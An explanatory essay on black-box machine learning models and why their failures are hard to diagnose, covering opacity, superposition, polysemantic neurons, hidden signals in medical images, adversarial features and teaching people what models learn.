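# Black-box machine learning models and the difficulty of diagnosing their failures

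## Black-box models, learned features and what it means to diagnose a failure

A black-box model is a machine learning model whose outputs people can observe but whose way of reaching them they do not understand. Many models now in use are black boxes, including classifiers that detect disease in X-ray images, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and the large language models behind chatbots. Programmers write the procedure that trains such a model, but not the rules by which it turns an input into an output. Training produces those rules, which may rest on patterns that no developer chose or could name. When the model fails, there may be nobody who can explain why. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that computer scientists struggle to explain both why a model gives a certain output and why some models do so well on new data.

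### How training produces features without a designer

A small image classifier shows where the patterns come from. It takes a picture of a handwritten digit and outputs which of the ten digits it is. People do this at a glance, but hardly anyone could write rules for a computer to do it. *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson on 3Blue1Brown's mathematics website, builds a neural network for the task out of very simple parts.

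Each picture is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it enters the network as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The network consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron holds one number, its activation. The neurons stand in layers: 784 in the input layer, one for each pixel, then two hidden layers of 16 each, then 10 in the output layer, one for each digit. The output neuron with the highest activation gives the network's answer. Every neuron after the input layer gets its activation from the layer before it, by the formula

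a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations in the previous layer. The weights w₁ to wₙ determine how much each activation counts for or against the neuron becoming active. The bias b raises or lowers the total that the neuron needs before it becomes active, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer alone has 784 × 16 weights and 16 biases. With the later layers included, the network has 13,002 adjustable numbers. A representation is the list of activations by which a network encodes an input at one of its layers, so this network's representation of a picture at a hidden layer is the sixteen activations that the picture produces there.

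Nobody sets the 13,002 numbers by hand. They start at arbitrary values and training adjusts them, in steps that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe in a review of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The computer runs a labelled picture through the network and compares the ten outputs with the desired ones, which for a picture of a 5 are a 1 at the output for 5 and a 0 everywhere else. An error function turns the mismatch into a single number. One choice is E = ½ Σ (y − t)², where y is an output and t is its target. A method by the name of backpropagation then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how fast E would rise or fall if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

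w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over many small batches of examples until the average error stops falling.

The training procedure doesn't specify which patterns, such as loops, strokes or corners, the model should detect. If detecting a loop at the top of the picture helps to lower the error, the weights may move towards values that detect one, but they may also move towards detecting some other pattern that helps as much. A learned feature is a pattern that a model has come to detect and use without anyone specifying it. Before deep learning, engineers designed the features themselves, which took skill and knowledge of the subject. LeCun and colleagues present avoiding this work as the key advantage of deep learning. But because nobody designed the learned features, there is also no designer to ask what a feature is for.

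3Blue1Brown had hoped that the digit classifier's first hidden layer would pick out short edges and that the second would combine them into loops and lines. LeCun and colleagues report a similar progression for image networks in general, from edges to small arrangements of edges to parts of familiar objects. *Analyzing our neural network* draws the 784 weights leading to a hidden neuron as a picture, and these pictures show loose blobs that look almost random. The two reports are compatible because the networks differ in design. The network that LeCun and colleagues use as their illustration is convolutional, meaning that its units process small patches and share weights across the image. In the digit classifier, each neuron in the first hidden layer receives all 784 pixels, and the training makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. The features a network learns therefore depend on its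 design and data, and a developer has to inspect the network to find out what they are. Inspecting neurons one at a time may not be enough, since a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions (superposition).

The classifier still works. Developers measure how well it works with a held-out test, which uses data they kept out of training. Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2025) reduces the practice to splitting the data, doing anything you like with the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. The small network classifies about 96% of new digits correctly, and some changes to its hidden layers raise that to about 98%. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and researchers now regard that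 test as solved.

Figures like these are aggregate metrics, which average a model's performance over a whole test set. The 96% figure doesn't show which digits make up the other 4%, or how the network handles inputs unlike anything in the test. When 3Blue1Brown fed the trained network random noise, the output for 5 was as strong as it would be for a real 5. According to the lesson, this happened because every training picture showed a clear digit of standard size in the middle of the frame, and the error function rewarded full confidence each time, so the training never pushed the network towards an uncertain answer.

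### Opacity, and to whom

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. First, a company or state may deliberately keep its algorithm secret. Second, the person concerned may lack the technical skill to read it. Third, machine learning itself may be the obstacle, because training optimises a great many numbers together and the result need not break down into the kind of steps people reason in. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and human reasoning, which even an expert with access to every file faces.

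The philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier given a general definition of opacity, with computer simulations in mind. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, so a classifier may be opaque to the doctor who uses it, less opaque to the engineer who trained it, and less still to the same engineer after a year of study. Humphreys also defines a stronger kind, in which a process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are too fast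 and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, apply the definition to trained models. A typical model has millions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Nobody can watch them all change during training or tell what the model does by reading the finished weights, so it is very hard to tell which patterns lie behind a prediction. They add that the equations in older scientific models contain terms for physical quantities such as temperature, while a network's weights usually don't represent such quantities.

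Whether a model is opaque depends on what counts as a relevant element, which Humphreys lets vary with the process. The digit classifier needs 12,960 multiplications for one picture, and a patient person with a calculator could do them all in a week or so. That person would have seen every step but still couldn't say what about the picture made the network classify it as a 5. The small network is therefore transparent to anyone with enough time if the relevant elements are the arithmetical steps, but opaque to nearly everybody if they are the learned features. Diagnosing a failure usually requires knowledge of the learned features, or some substitute for it.

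Writers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Alvarado's *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (2021) objects that accounts in the line of Humphreys and Burrell trace opacity to the limitations of the person, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning has a different source. If so, more skilled people would not remove it. *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, makes the more modest claim that neither users nor engineers can currently survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a language model's output. This leaves room for slow study afterwards and for better tools.

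### Access and understanding

The term "black box" often covers two different problems, lack of access and lack of understanding. Lack of access means that a person can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, through a web page or a programming interface, but can see nothing else. Lack of understanding means that people can inspect the weights but nobody can make sense of them. Of the forms of opacity Burrell describes, secrecy is a problem of access, while lack of skill and the mismatch with human reasoning are problems of understanding. A hospital that rents a diagnostic model from a vendor may face both problems at once.

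The developers of the largest models have full access to the weights, the training data and the records of the training runs. Even so, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that every leading AI laboratory now has a team trying to find out what its own models are doing. Alex Mallen, a safety researcher at Redwood Research whom they interviewed, compared making a model to growing something rather than designing its behaviours. A rule that forced companies to publish their weights would help outsiders catch up with the developers, who do not fully understand the models themselves. Published weights may also come without the training data, which can matter more than the weights for tracing the source of a fault.

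### The four steps of diagnosis

Diagnosing a failure involves noticing it, finding which cases it affects, explaining its cause, and repairing it. A person can succeed at one step and get stuck at the next. Noticing a failure requires only an output and some idea of what the output should have been. Finding the affected cases takes many outputs and a good guess about how to group them. Explaining the cause means identifying what in the model or its training produced the fault, and repairing it means removing the fault without causing others.

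A harmless fault in OpenAI's language models shows all four steps. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company noticed this partly by luck. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, the company began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few of the creatures asked for them to be included. Use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not look alarming, and the habit kept growing. A later analysis, after GPT-5.4, found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as in the rest.

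OpenAI's staff looked for the cause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an automatic score rates a model's outputs and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The score meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit had then spread to responses outside that personality, probably in part because model-written text was reused as training material. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the score and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for its use in Codex, the company's programming tool, OpenAI relied on a written instruction to the model.

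OpenAI's explanation concerns the model's training. The company does not say which features inside the model produced the goblins, and it did not need to know in order to fix the problem. The case was also fortunate in some ways, because a computer can count a word and OpenAI could search its own training records. Users noticed the habit through the interface, but they had no way to compare the scores. When a model misreads one kind of tumour, there is no odd word for users to notice.

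### Why a learned error has no line

Faults in ordinary software can be extremely expensive and still be easy to locate in principle. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) recall in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Finding the faulty lines in such a system may take weeks, but a programmer who has found them can read them, see why they fail, and change them without altering the rest of the program.

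The classifier that labels noise as a 5 has no such line. Its code correctly multiplies, adds and applies σ. The wrong answer comes from all 13,002 numbers together, which also give the right answer for most real digits. A developer might add pictures of noise to the training set and train again. This could well work, but it would change weights throughout the network, and some digits that the old version got right might come out wrong. Some model faults can be traced to a particular change. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with these easier faults, which show up as a sudden drop in a test score or a jump in a training measurement.

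Sculley and colleagues, who wrote from experience of running such systems at Google, call the general difficulty the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model uses the inputs x₁ to xₙ. (They call these inputs features, but engineers chose them, so they differ from learned features.) If the distribution of x₁ changes and the model is retrained, the weights on all the other inputs may change too, because the value training gives each weight depends on the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect. The principle also applies to training settings, data selection and the rule for when to stop training.

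In one example from Sculley and colleagues, another team supplies an input signal that has been slightly miscalibrated from the start, and the model's weights have adapted to the error. When the other team corrects the mistake without telling anyone, the model suddenly gets worse. Both teams have acted sensibly, and the fault lies in neither team's code. In ordinary software, programmers limit such effects by using modules, which interact only through narrow, well-defined boundaries, so that they can change one part and leave the others alone. Sculley and colleagues explain that this is hard in machine learning because people use it exactly when they cannot state the desired behaviour in code without depending on outside data, so they cannot state what each module should guarantee either.

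The paper reports engineering experience rather than measurements, so it does not show how often a change does damage or how much. "Everything" is also too strong if taken literally, since many changes to a model turn out to be harmless. But the principle does establish that developers cannot assume a change will be harmless, so after any repair they have to test the whole model again, including the cases that used to work. For the same reason, the paper proposes keeping frozen copies of input signals until someone has checked the new version, watching for shifts in the model's predictions, and measuring performance separately on different groups of cases.

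People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some think thorough testing can justify trust in a model that nobody understands. Others would use models simple enough for a person to read, especially where mistakes do serious harm. Interpretability researchers want to keep the powerful networks and recover the features inside them. A fourth group wants organisations to write down and share what they know about a model, so that its truck factor (the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave the project unable to continue) is higher than one or two. The choice between these views depends largely on two questions of fact: how much a good average score can hide, and whether people can diagnose failures without understanding the learned features.

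## Why learned features resist explanation

A developer who wants to know which learned features produced a wrong prediction has to find the features inside the network and then recognise what they are. Finding them is hard because a network may spread one feature over many neurons and use each neuron for many features. Recognising them can be hard even after the developer isolates them, because people have no name for some patterns that predict well.

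### Superposition

Superposition, the overlapping storage of features, is the obstacle that researchers understand best in mathematical terms. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with d neurons has a d-dimensional space. If feature i has the direction wᵢ, a list of d numbers with total length 1, and is present with strength xᵢ, then the representation is the sum

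h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

A later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with wⱼ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For two directions of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. The reading for feature j is therefore

wⱼ · h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(wᵢ · wⱼ), summed over all i other than j

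The term xⱼ is the correct reading, and the rest is interference from other features. Features whose directions are at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a space of d dimensions has at most d such directions.

A network can tolerate some interference because most features are rare. Most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. Features that seldom occur together can share dimensions and rarely interfere. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in a single number, +1 for one and −1 for the other. It can read either feature when only one is present, but when both are present they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is.

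Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment the network had two dimensions for five features, some more important than others. When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a regular pentagon.

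A network without the ReLU never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Its error is roughly

L ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and the length |wᵢ| can now vary between 0 (not stored) and 1 (fully stored). Storing another feature lowers the first sum, but overlaps raise the second. The ReLU makes some overlaps free. If only one feature is active, any other feature whose direction points away from it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into zero. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

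"Importance" here means how much a feature helps lower the training error. A sign of a rare disease may matter enormously to a patient who has it but do little to lower the average error, so training may drop it or make it share dimensions with other features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition and adds that safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. An error function that only averages over cases does not reward cleaner directions for these features.

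### Why high dimensions have so much room

Real layers often have thousands of dimensions, where overlaps between directions can be much smaller than in two. If u and v are random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can turn the axes so that u points along the first one. The dot product u · v is then v₁, the first entry of v. Since v has length 1, the squares of its d entries add up to 1. No entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average, and the typical size of v₁ is about 1/√d. Random directions overlap by about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and by about 0.01 in 10,000.

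Careful placement can't improve on this by much. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use a classical result, the Welch–Rankin bound, according to which the largest overlap among n directions in d dimensions is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than d, this is also close to 1/√d. Among a great many random directions, the pair that overlaps most will exceed that value. If a network can tolerate a small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

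Interference grows as more features become active at once. With k active features in random directions in a d-dimensional space, the unwanted contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel, leaving a total of about √(k/d). For 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions, that total is about 0.1, which a negative bias can remove without losing a feature that is present at full strength.

### The pentagon and its failures

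The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. Its five features, numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, are unit vectors spaced 72° apart. The dot product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two directions that are not neighbours is cos 144° = −0.809. Each feature is read out as ReLU(s − 0.309), where s is the dot product of its direction with the representation. Subtracting 0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours.

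If only feature 1 is present, it scores 1 before the bias is added, features 2 and 5 score 0.309, and features 3 and 4 score −0.809. After the bias and the ReLU, only feature 1 has a nonzero score, so the network identifies it correctly. The network also identifies two neighbouring features correctly when they are present together. For example, features 1 and 2 each score 1.309 before the bias, while the other three have negative scores.

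Now suppose features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both present. Each scores 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which is below the threshold of 0.309, so the network detects neither. Feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, scores 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618, so the network wrongly detects it.

| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
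| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A better readout would not necessarily help. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so when both are active at full strength, they have the same representation as feature 2 at 0.618 strength. If features can occur at any strength, as they do in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, no later layer can distinguish the two cases.

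Testing the five features one at a time will reveal no fault. The fault appears only in certain combinations, which are rare because each feature is rare, and that rarity is also what made sharing worthwhile. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. About one input in 2,000 then contains a pair of non-neighbours and no other feature (5 × 0.01² × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0005), and a test set of 1,000 inputs has roughly a 60% chance of containing no such case. The error is also hard to see in the output, which looks like an ordinary report of feature 2. If features 1 and 3 occur together more often in use than they did in training, the error becomes more common even though the model has not changed.

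Larger spaces have a similar gap between typical and worst cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study features that are either on or off, with the same form of readout. For n features whose directions are spread as evenly as possible in d dimensions, they prove that the network correctly identifies every combination of up to roughly √d active features. For random combinations, it succeeds with high probability up to roughly d/log n. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 100 and 700 active features, ignoring constant factors. Between these limits, some combinations fail, but a tester who samples at random will seldom find one.

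All these results concern artificial features that the experimenters chose. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. There is some evidence that superposition occurs in real networks. In one study of word representations that Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite, the representation of "tie" was a sum of several directions, the most important of which related to clothing and to competition results.

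Superposition also makes it harder to generalise from one explained case to others. In an informal research note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider connections that superposition in the weights creates between features. They have come to regard these connections as a central problem in going from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole. A developer who has explained one wrong answer would want to do this to predict which other answers will be wrong.

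### Neurons that respond to several things

The most visible sign that learned features are hard to explain is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that activates for city names, date formats, pieces of code and proper names. When a network stores more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because other arrangements can also produce one.

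A neuron can look polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, simply because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, A in the direction (0.71, 0.71) and B in the direction (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron has an activation of 0.71 whichever feature is present. But the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and a dot product recovers each one perfectly. Elhage and colleagues explain that in some layers, features have no particular reason to align with individual neurons. Any invertible linear transformation of the representation could be undone in the next set of weights, leaving the network's outputs unchanged. Applying a ReLU to each neuron separately encourages features to align with neurons, but they don't always do so.

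A learned feature may also be hard to explain because the observer lacks the concept it represents. For example, a neuron that responds to whales, bats and dogs would seem to mix unrelated things to someone who had no concept of a mammal.

A developer's next step depends on why the features are hard to explain. If the network has only rotated its features, a change of axes separates them without loss. If they are in superposition, no change of axes can put them all at right angles, so the developer needs a method that relies on each feature being active only rarely, such as a sparse autoencoder. If a feature represents an unfamiliar concept, somebody still has to learn that concept after the feature has been separated from the others.

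### Features that are not single directions

Each feature discussed so far has been a single direction, but a network may also encode information in other ways. Suppose a feature is present when exactly one of two neurons is active. No direction gives both (1,0) and (0,1) a higher score than both (0,0) and (1,1), because the two pairs of scores always add up to the same total. A further layer with a ReLU can extract this information, but researchers won't find it by looking for a direction. Elhage and colleagues expect such encodings to be inefficient for networks, since reading them takes more than one step.

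Some features need more than one direction. The way an object is facing, for example, returns to its starting point after 360°, so its values form a circle, which doesn't fit on a line. Adding up directions also loses information about which property belongs to which object. The directions for blue, red, triangle and square have the same sum whether the triangle is blue and the square is red or the other way round. A network that can tell these two cases apart must represent more than that sum.

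In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) tried to measure how much is lost when a language model's activations are described as sums of a few directions. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder to describe activations from a middle layer of a three-billion-parameter model this way, then used a second component to predict the remaining error from both sums and products of the autoencoder's features. This reduced the remaining error by about 23%. Sums accounted for 95.5% of the correction, and the non-linear part for the other 4.5%.

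Claflin then altered the strength of one of the combined features and measured how the model's preference changed between formal and casual words and between emotional and neutral ones. The effects of formality and emotion were not purely additive (p = 0.027). This is fairly weak evidence, because Claflin chose the feature from 7,500 for its strong response to these same conditions and studied only one layer of one model. On these figures, directions capture most of what the layer encodes, but the small remainder could still matter for diagnosis if it affects how two familiar features act together.

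### Could anyone recover the features in principle?

In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) combine three bodies of research to argue that the hidden variables behind a network's data can be recovered from the network. Identifiability theory studies when data determine the variables behind them. It implies that if variables such as "elephant" or "pink" generate the pictures a network sees, a network trained to classify those pictures will represent the variables as a linear mixture. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero, gives the conditions for undoing this mixture. Tests with people show whether the recovered features make sense to them.

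*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), an earlier version of the article, describes a small demonstration in which Klindt and colleagues gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the network's representations of the first two pictures was close to its representation of the third. The effect held statistically across ten more examples, but did not appear when the pictures' pixels were added instead.

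For the second step, the theory requires roughly

M > K log(N/K)

where M is the number of neurons, N the number of features and K the largest number active at once. A layer of 4,096 neurons could then hold ten million features, provided that no more than about 400 were active at a time (taking natural logarithms and ignoring a constant factor).

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the steps don't fully fit together. The theorem behind the first step assumes as many hidden variables as neurons, while superposition means there are more variables than neurons. The theorem also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error and that the data arise in a particular way. Standard compressed sensing assumes the feature directions are known, but a developer has to estimate both the directions and the strength of every feature from the activations. Finding the best sparse description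 is computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it. The framework is best read as a list of conditions under which recovery would work, and nobody has shown that a large commercial model meets them.

The third step has had encouraging results with word representations. In one task, people have to find the intruder among words that a feature groups together. Their precision rose from 46% to 92% in one study when sparse features replaced the dimensions of an older method. But the answer can depend on context. Given "apple", "orange" and "android", a person thinking of fruit picks out "android", while a person thinking of phones picks out "orange".

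The step also assumes that the true features are easier for people to interpret than mixtures of them, an assumption that matters a great deal for diagnosis. Elhage and colleagues chose not to define features as things people understand. They give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and might discover a chemical structure that nobody recognises at first.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. It measures their success by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient in a given group than to a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on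 X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The results also held on data from other hospitals.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the models did this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body-mass index reached 0.65, far below the image models. Removing the information about bone density from the images made little difference, and the AUC for Black patients in one dataset was still 0.96.

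The researchers also could not trace the signal to one part of the image. In most cases, the model did nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When they covered the regions that a saliency map (a map of the pixels that most influence the output) marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. It also stayed high when they filtered out everything but the finest detail, leaving images in which a person could see no anatomy. They could not name any property of the images that explained the result.

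Later studies have partly explained how models predict race from chest x-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, discarded the structure of each image and kept only the number of pixels in each shade of grey. Models could still predict race from these counts with an AUC of up to 0.77, compared with 0.99 for full images. The 0.77 may exaggerate how much the shades reveal about patients, because it comes from data pooled across several institutions. The same task gave 0.60 on the largest dataset alone and 0.66 on the others pooled without it, so the best model may partly have learned to distinguish hospitals with different mixes of patients.

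According to a short review in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), technical settings such as the position in which the X-ray is taken also contribute a great deal to the racial signal. This is somewhat at odds with Gichoya and colleagues, who found that models trained on images from a single machine or hospital still did well. Brightness and technique seem to explain part of the signal, but nobody has accounted for all of it.

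A model that can learn to predict race doesn't necessarily use race when it diagnoses disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a test of models trained only to detect disease. The researchers froze the part of each model that produces the representation and trained a new final part to predict age, race or sex from it. The representations contained significant information about all three. Sutariya and Petersen used a similar method and found much less information about race, with an AUC of about 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on data from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but did not lower it on data from the original hospital. They also describe earlier work in which disease models contained about as much information about race as a network trained on everyday photographs,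 which suggests that the disease models had learned little, if any, use of race as a shortcut.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors did not know how to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a network, trained on data from 284,335 patients, that predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age to within about three and a quarter years on average. Maps of the regions that influenced the predictions highlighted structures such as the optic disc and the blood vessels. Such maps show which parts of the image the model relies on, but not whether it uses their width, colour or shape.

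In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained an image generator alongside a classifier, so that the generated pictures preserved whatever the classifier was sensitive to. They then searched for the generator settings that most changed the classifier's output, and used them to produce pairs of pictures that differed in only one property. A panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists examined each pair and proposed what the property was and why it might help the classifier.

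The method revealed visible differences in the retina associated with sex that were previously unknown but plausible given existing research on the body. Other properties were more ordinary. A classifier for low haemoglobin in photographs of the outer eye was sensitive to eye make-up, and one for abnormal chest X-rays was sensitive to underexposure. Nobody had named these properties beforehand, but people recognised them once they saw them in isolation. Lang and colleagues present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses, because a property can change the output without being causally connected to the disease.

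### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful patterns in images are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such changes work because they alter patterns that predict the right answer. They call a feature f useful if it correlates with the correct label y, here +1 or −1, so that the average of y · f(x) over inputs x is positive. A feature is robust if this correlation survives the worst small change to x that an adversary could make. A non-robust feature is useful, but a tiny change to x can reverse the correlation.

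The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers chose a random new class for each training picture, altered the picture imperceptibly until an existing network assigned it to that class, and replaced the label with the new one. To a person, the new labels look meaningless, since a picture of a dog may be labeled "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training pictures had no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes.

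The experiment shows that such features exist but does not describe any of them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed changes that fool a network but teach a second network nothing about ordinary pictures, so not every adversarial example relies on such features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as learning without labels. These features may therefore depend partly on how a network learns, and be less a property of the pictures than the original paper's title implies.

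Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition is another source of adversarial vulnerability, because it leaves small overlaps between features that an adversary could exploit. Bereska et al. (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that training a network to resist adversarial changes can make it more robust while increasing the number of features it represents, which is evidence against a simple version of this idea.

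### Can people learn a model's concepts?

The evidence on X-rays doesn't establish that the best models rely on patterns beyond human understanding. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a model surpassed three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience, at reading sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. But the researchers had trained a classifier for the task on top of the model, and they deliberately gave the radiologists no training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the radiologists could have learned the task.

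A study of chess tried to teach people what a model had learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, worked with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without human games to learn from. They looked for concepts in the form of directions in its representation. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior lines that it had considered. They then searched for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

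v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the representation of a position in the preferred line and z⁻ that of the corresponding position in an inferior line. The direction thus captures something that distinguishes AlphaZero's choice from the alternatives.

The researchers kept a concept only if it was teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether it was new, they checked whether representations of positions from AlphaZero's own games accounted for the concept better than representations of positions from human games.

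Four leading grandmasters took part in the human study. They first solved positions that exemplified the selected concepts, then saw the moves and continuations that AlphaZero preferred in those positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last round than in the first. They had received no verbal definition of the concepts, only examples and AlphaZero's play.

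This is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman model has learned, but weaker evidence about how much they can learn. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, and the ones they discarded may include some that no person could learn. Being able to choose the right move is also different from being able to explain the concept, and a developer who has to explain a failure to others needs both abilities.

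Chess is unusually well suited to learning from a model. AlphaZero can show a good continuation for any position, and the player can work out on the board why the alternatives are worse. A radiologist shown a thousand correctly labelled X-rays has no comparable way to work out what in each picture led to its label.

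## The case for trusting a tested model that nobody understands

A radiologist who can't tell which features a network uses might still be right to believe its diagnoses if it has been accurate on enough similar patients. On this view, understanding a model's learned features is helpful but not necessary for trusting it. The view has roots in statistics, medicine and the theory of knowledge.

### Prediction as the standard

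An influential early defence came from a statistician. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, pictured nature as a black box that takes in variables x and puts out responses y, and described two cultures of studying it. Data modellers, by Breiman's estimate 98% of statisticians, assume a form for the inside of the box. A common choice is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ + ε

where ε is random noise. They estimate the coefficients b₀ to bₘ from data and read them as information about how nature works. Algorithmic modellers treat the inside of the box as unknown. They look for any function f(x) that predicts y accurately in a held-out test, and they will accept a neural network if it does this well.

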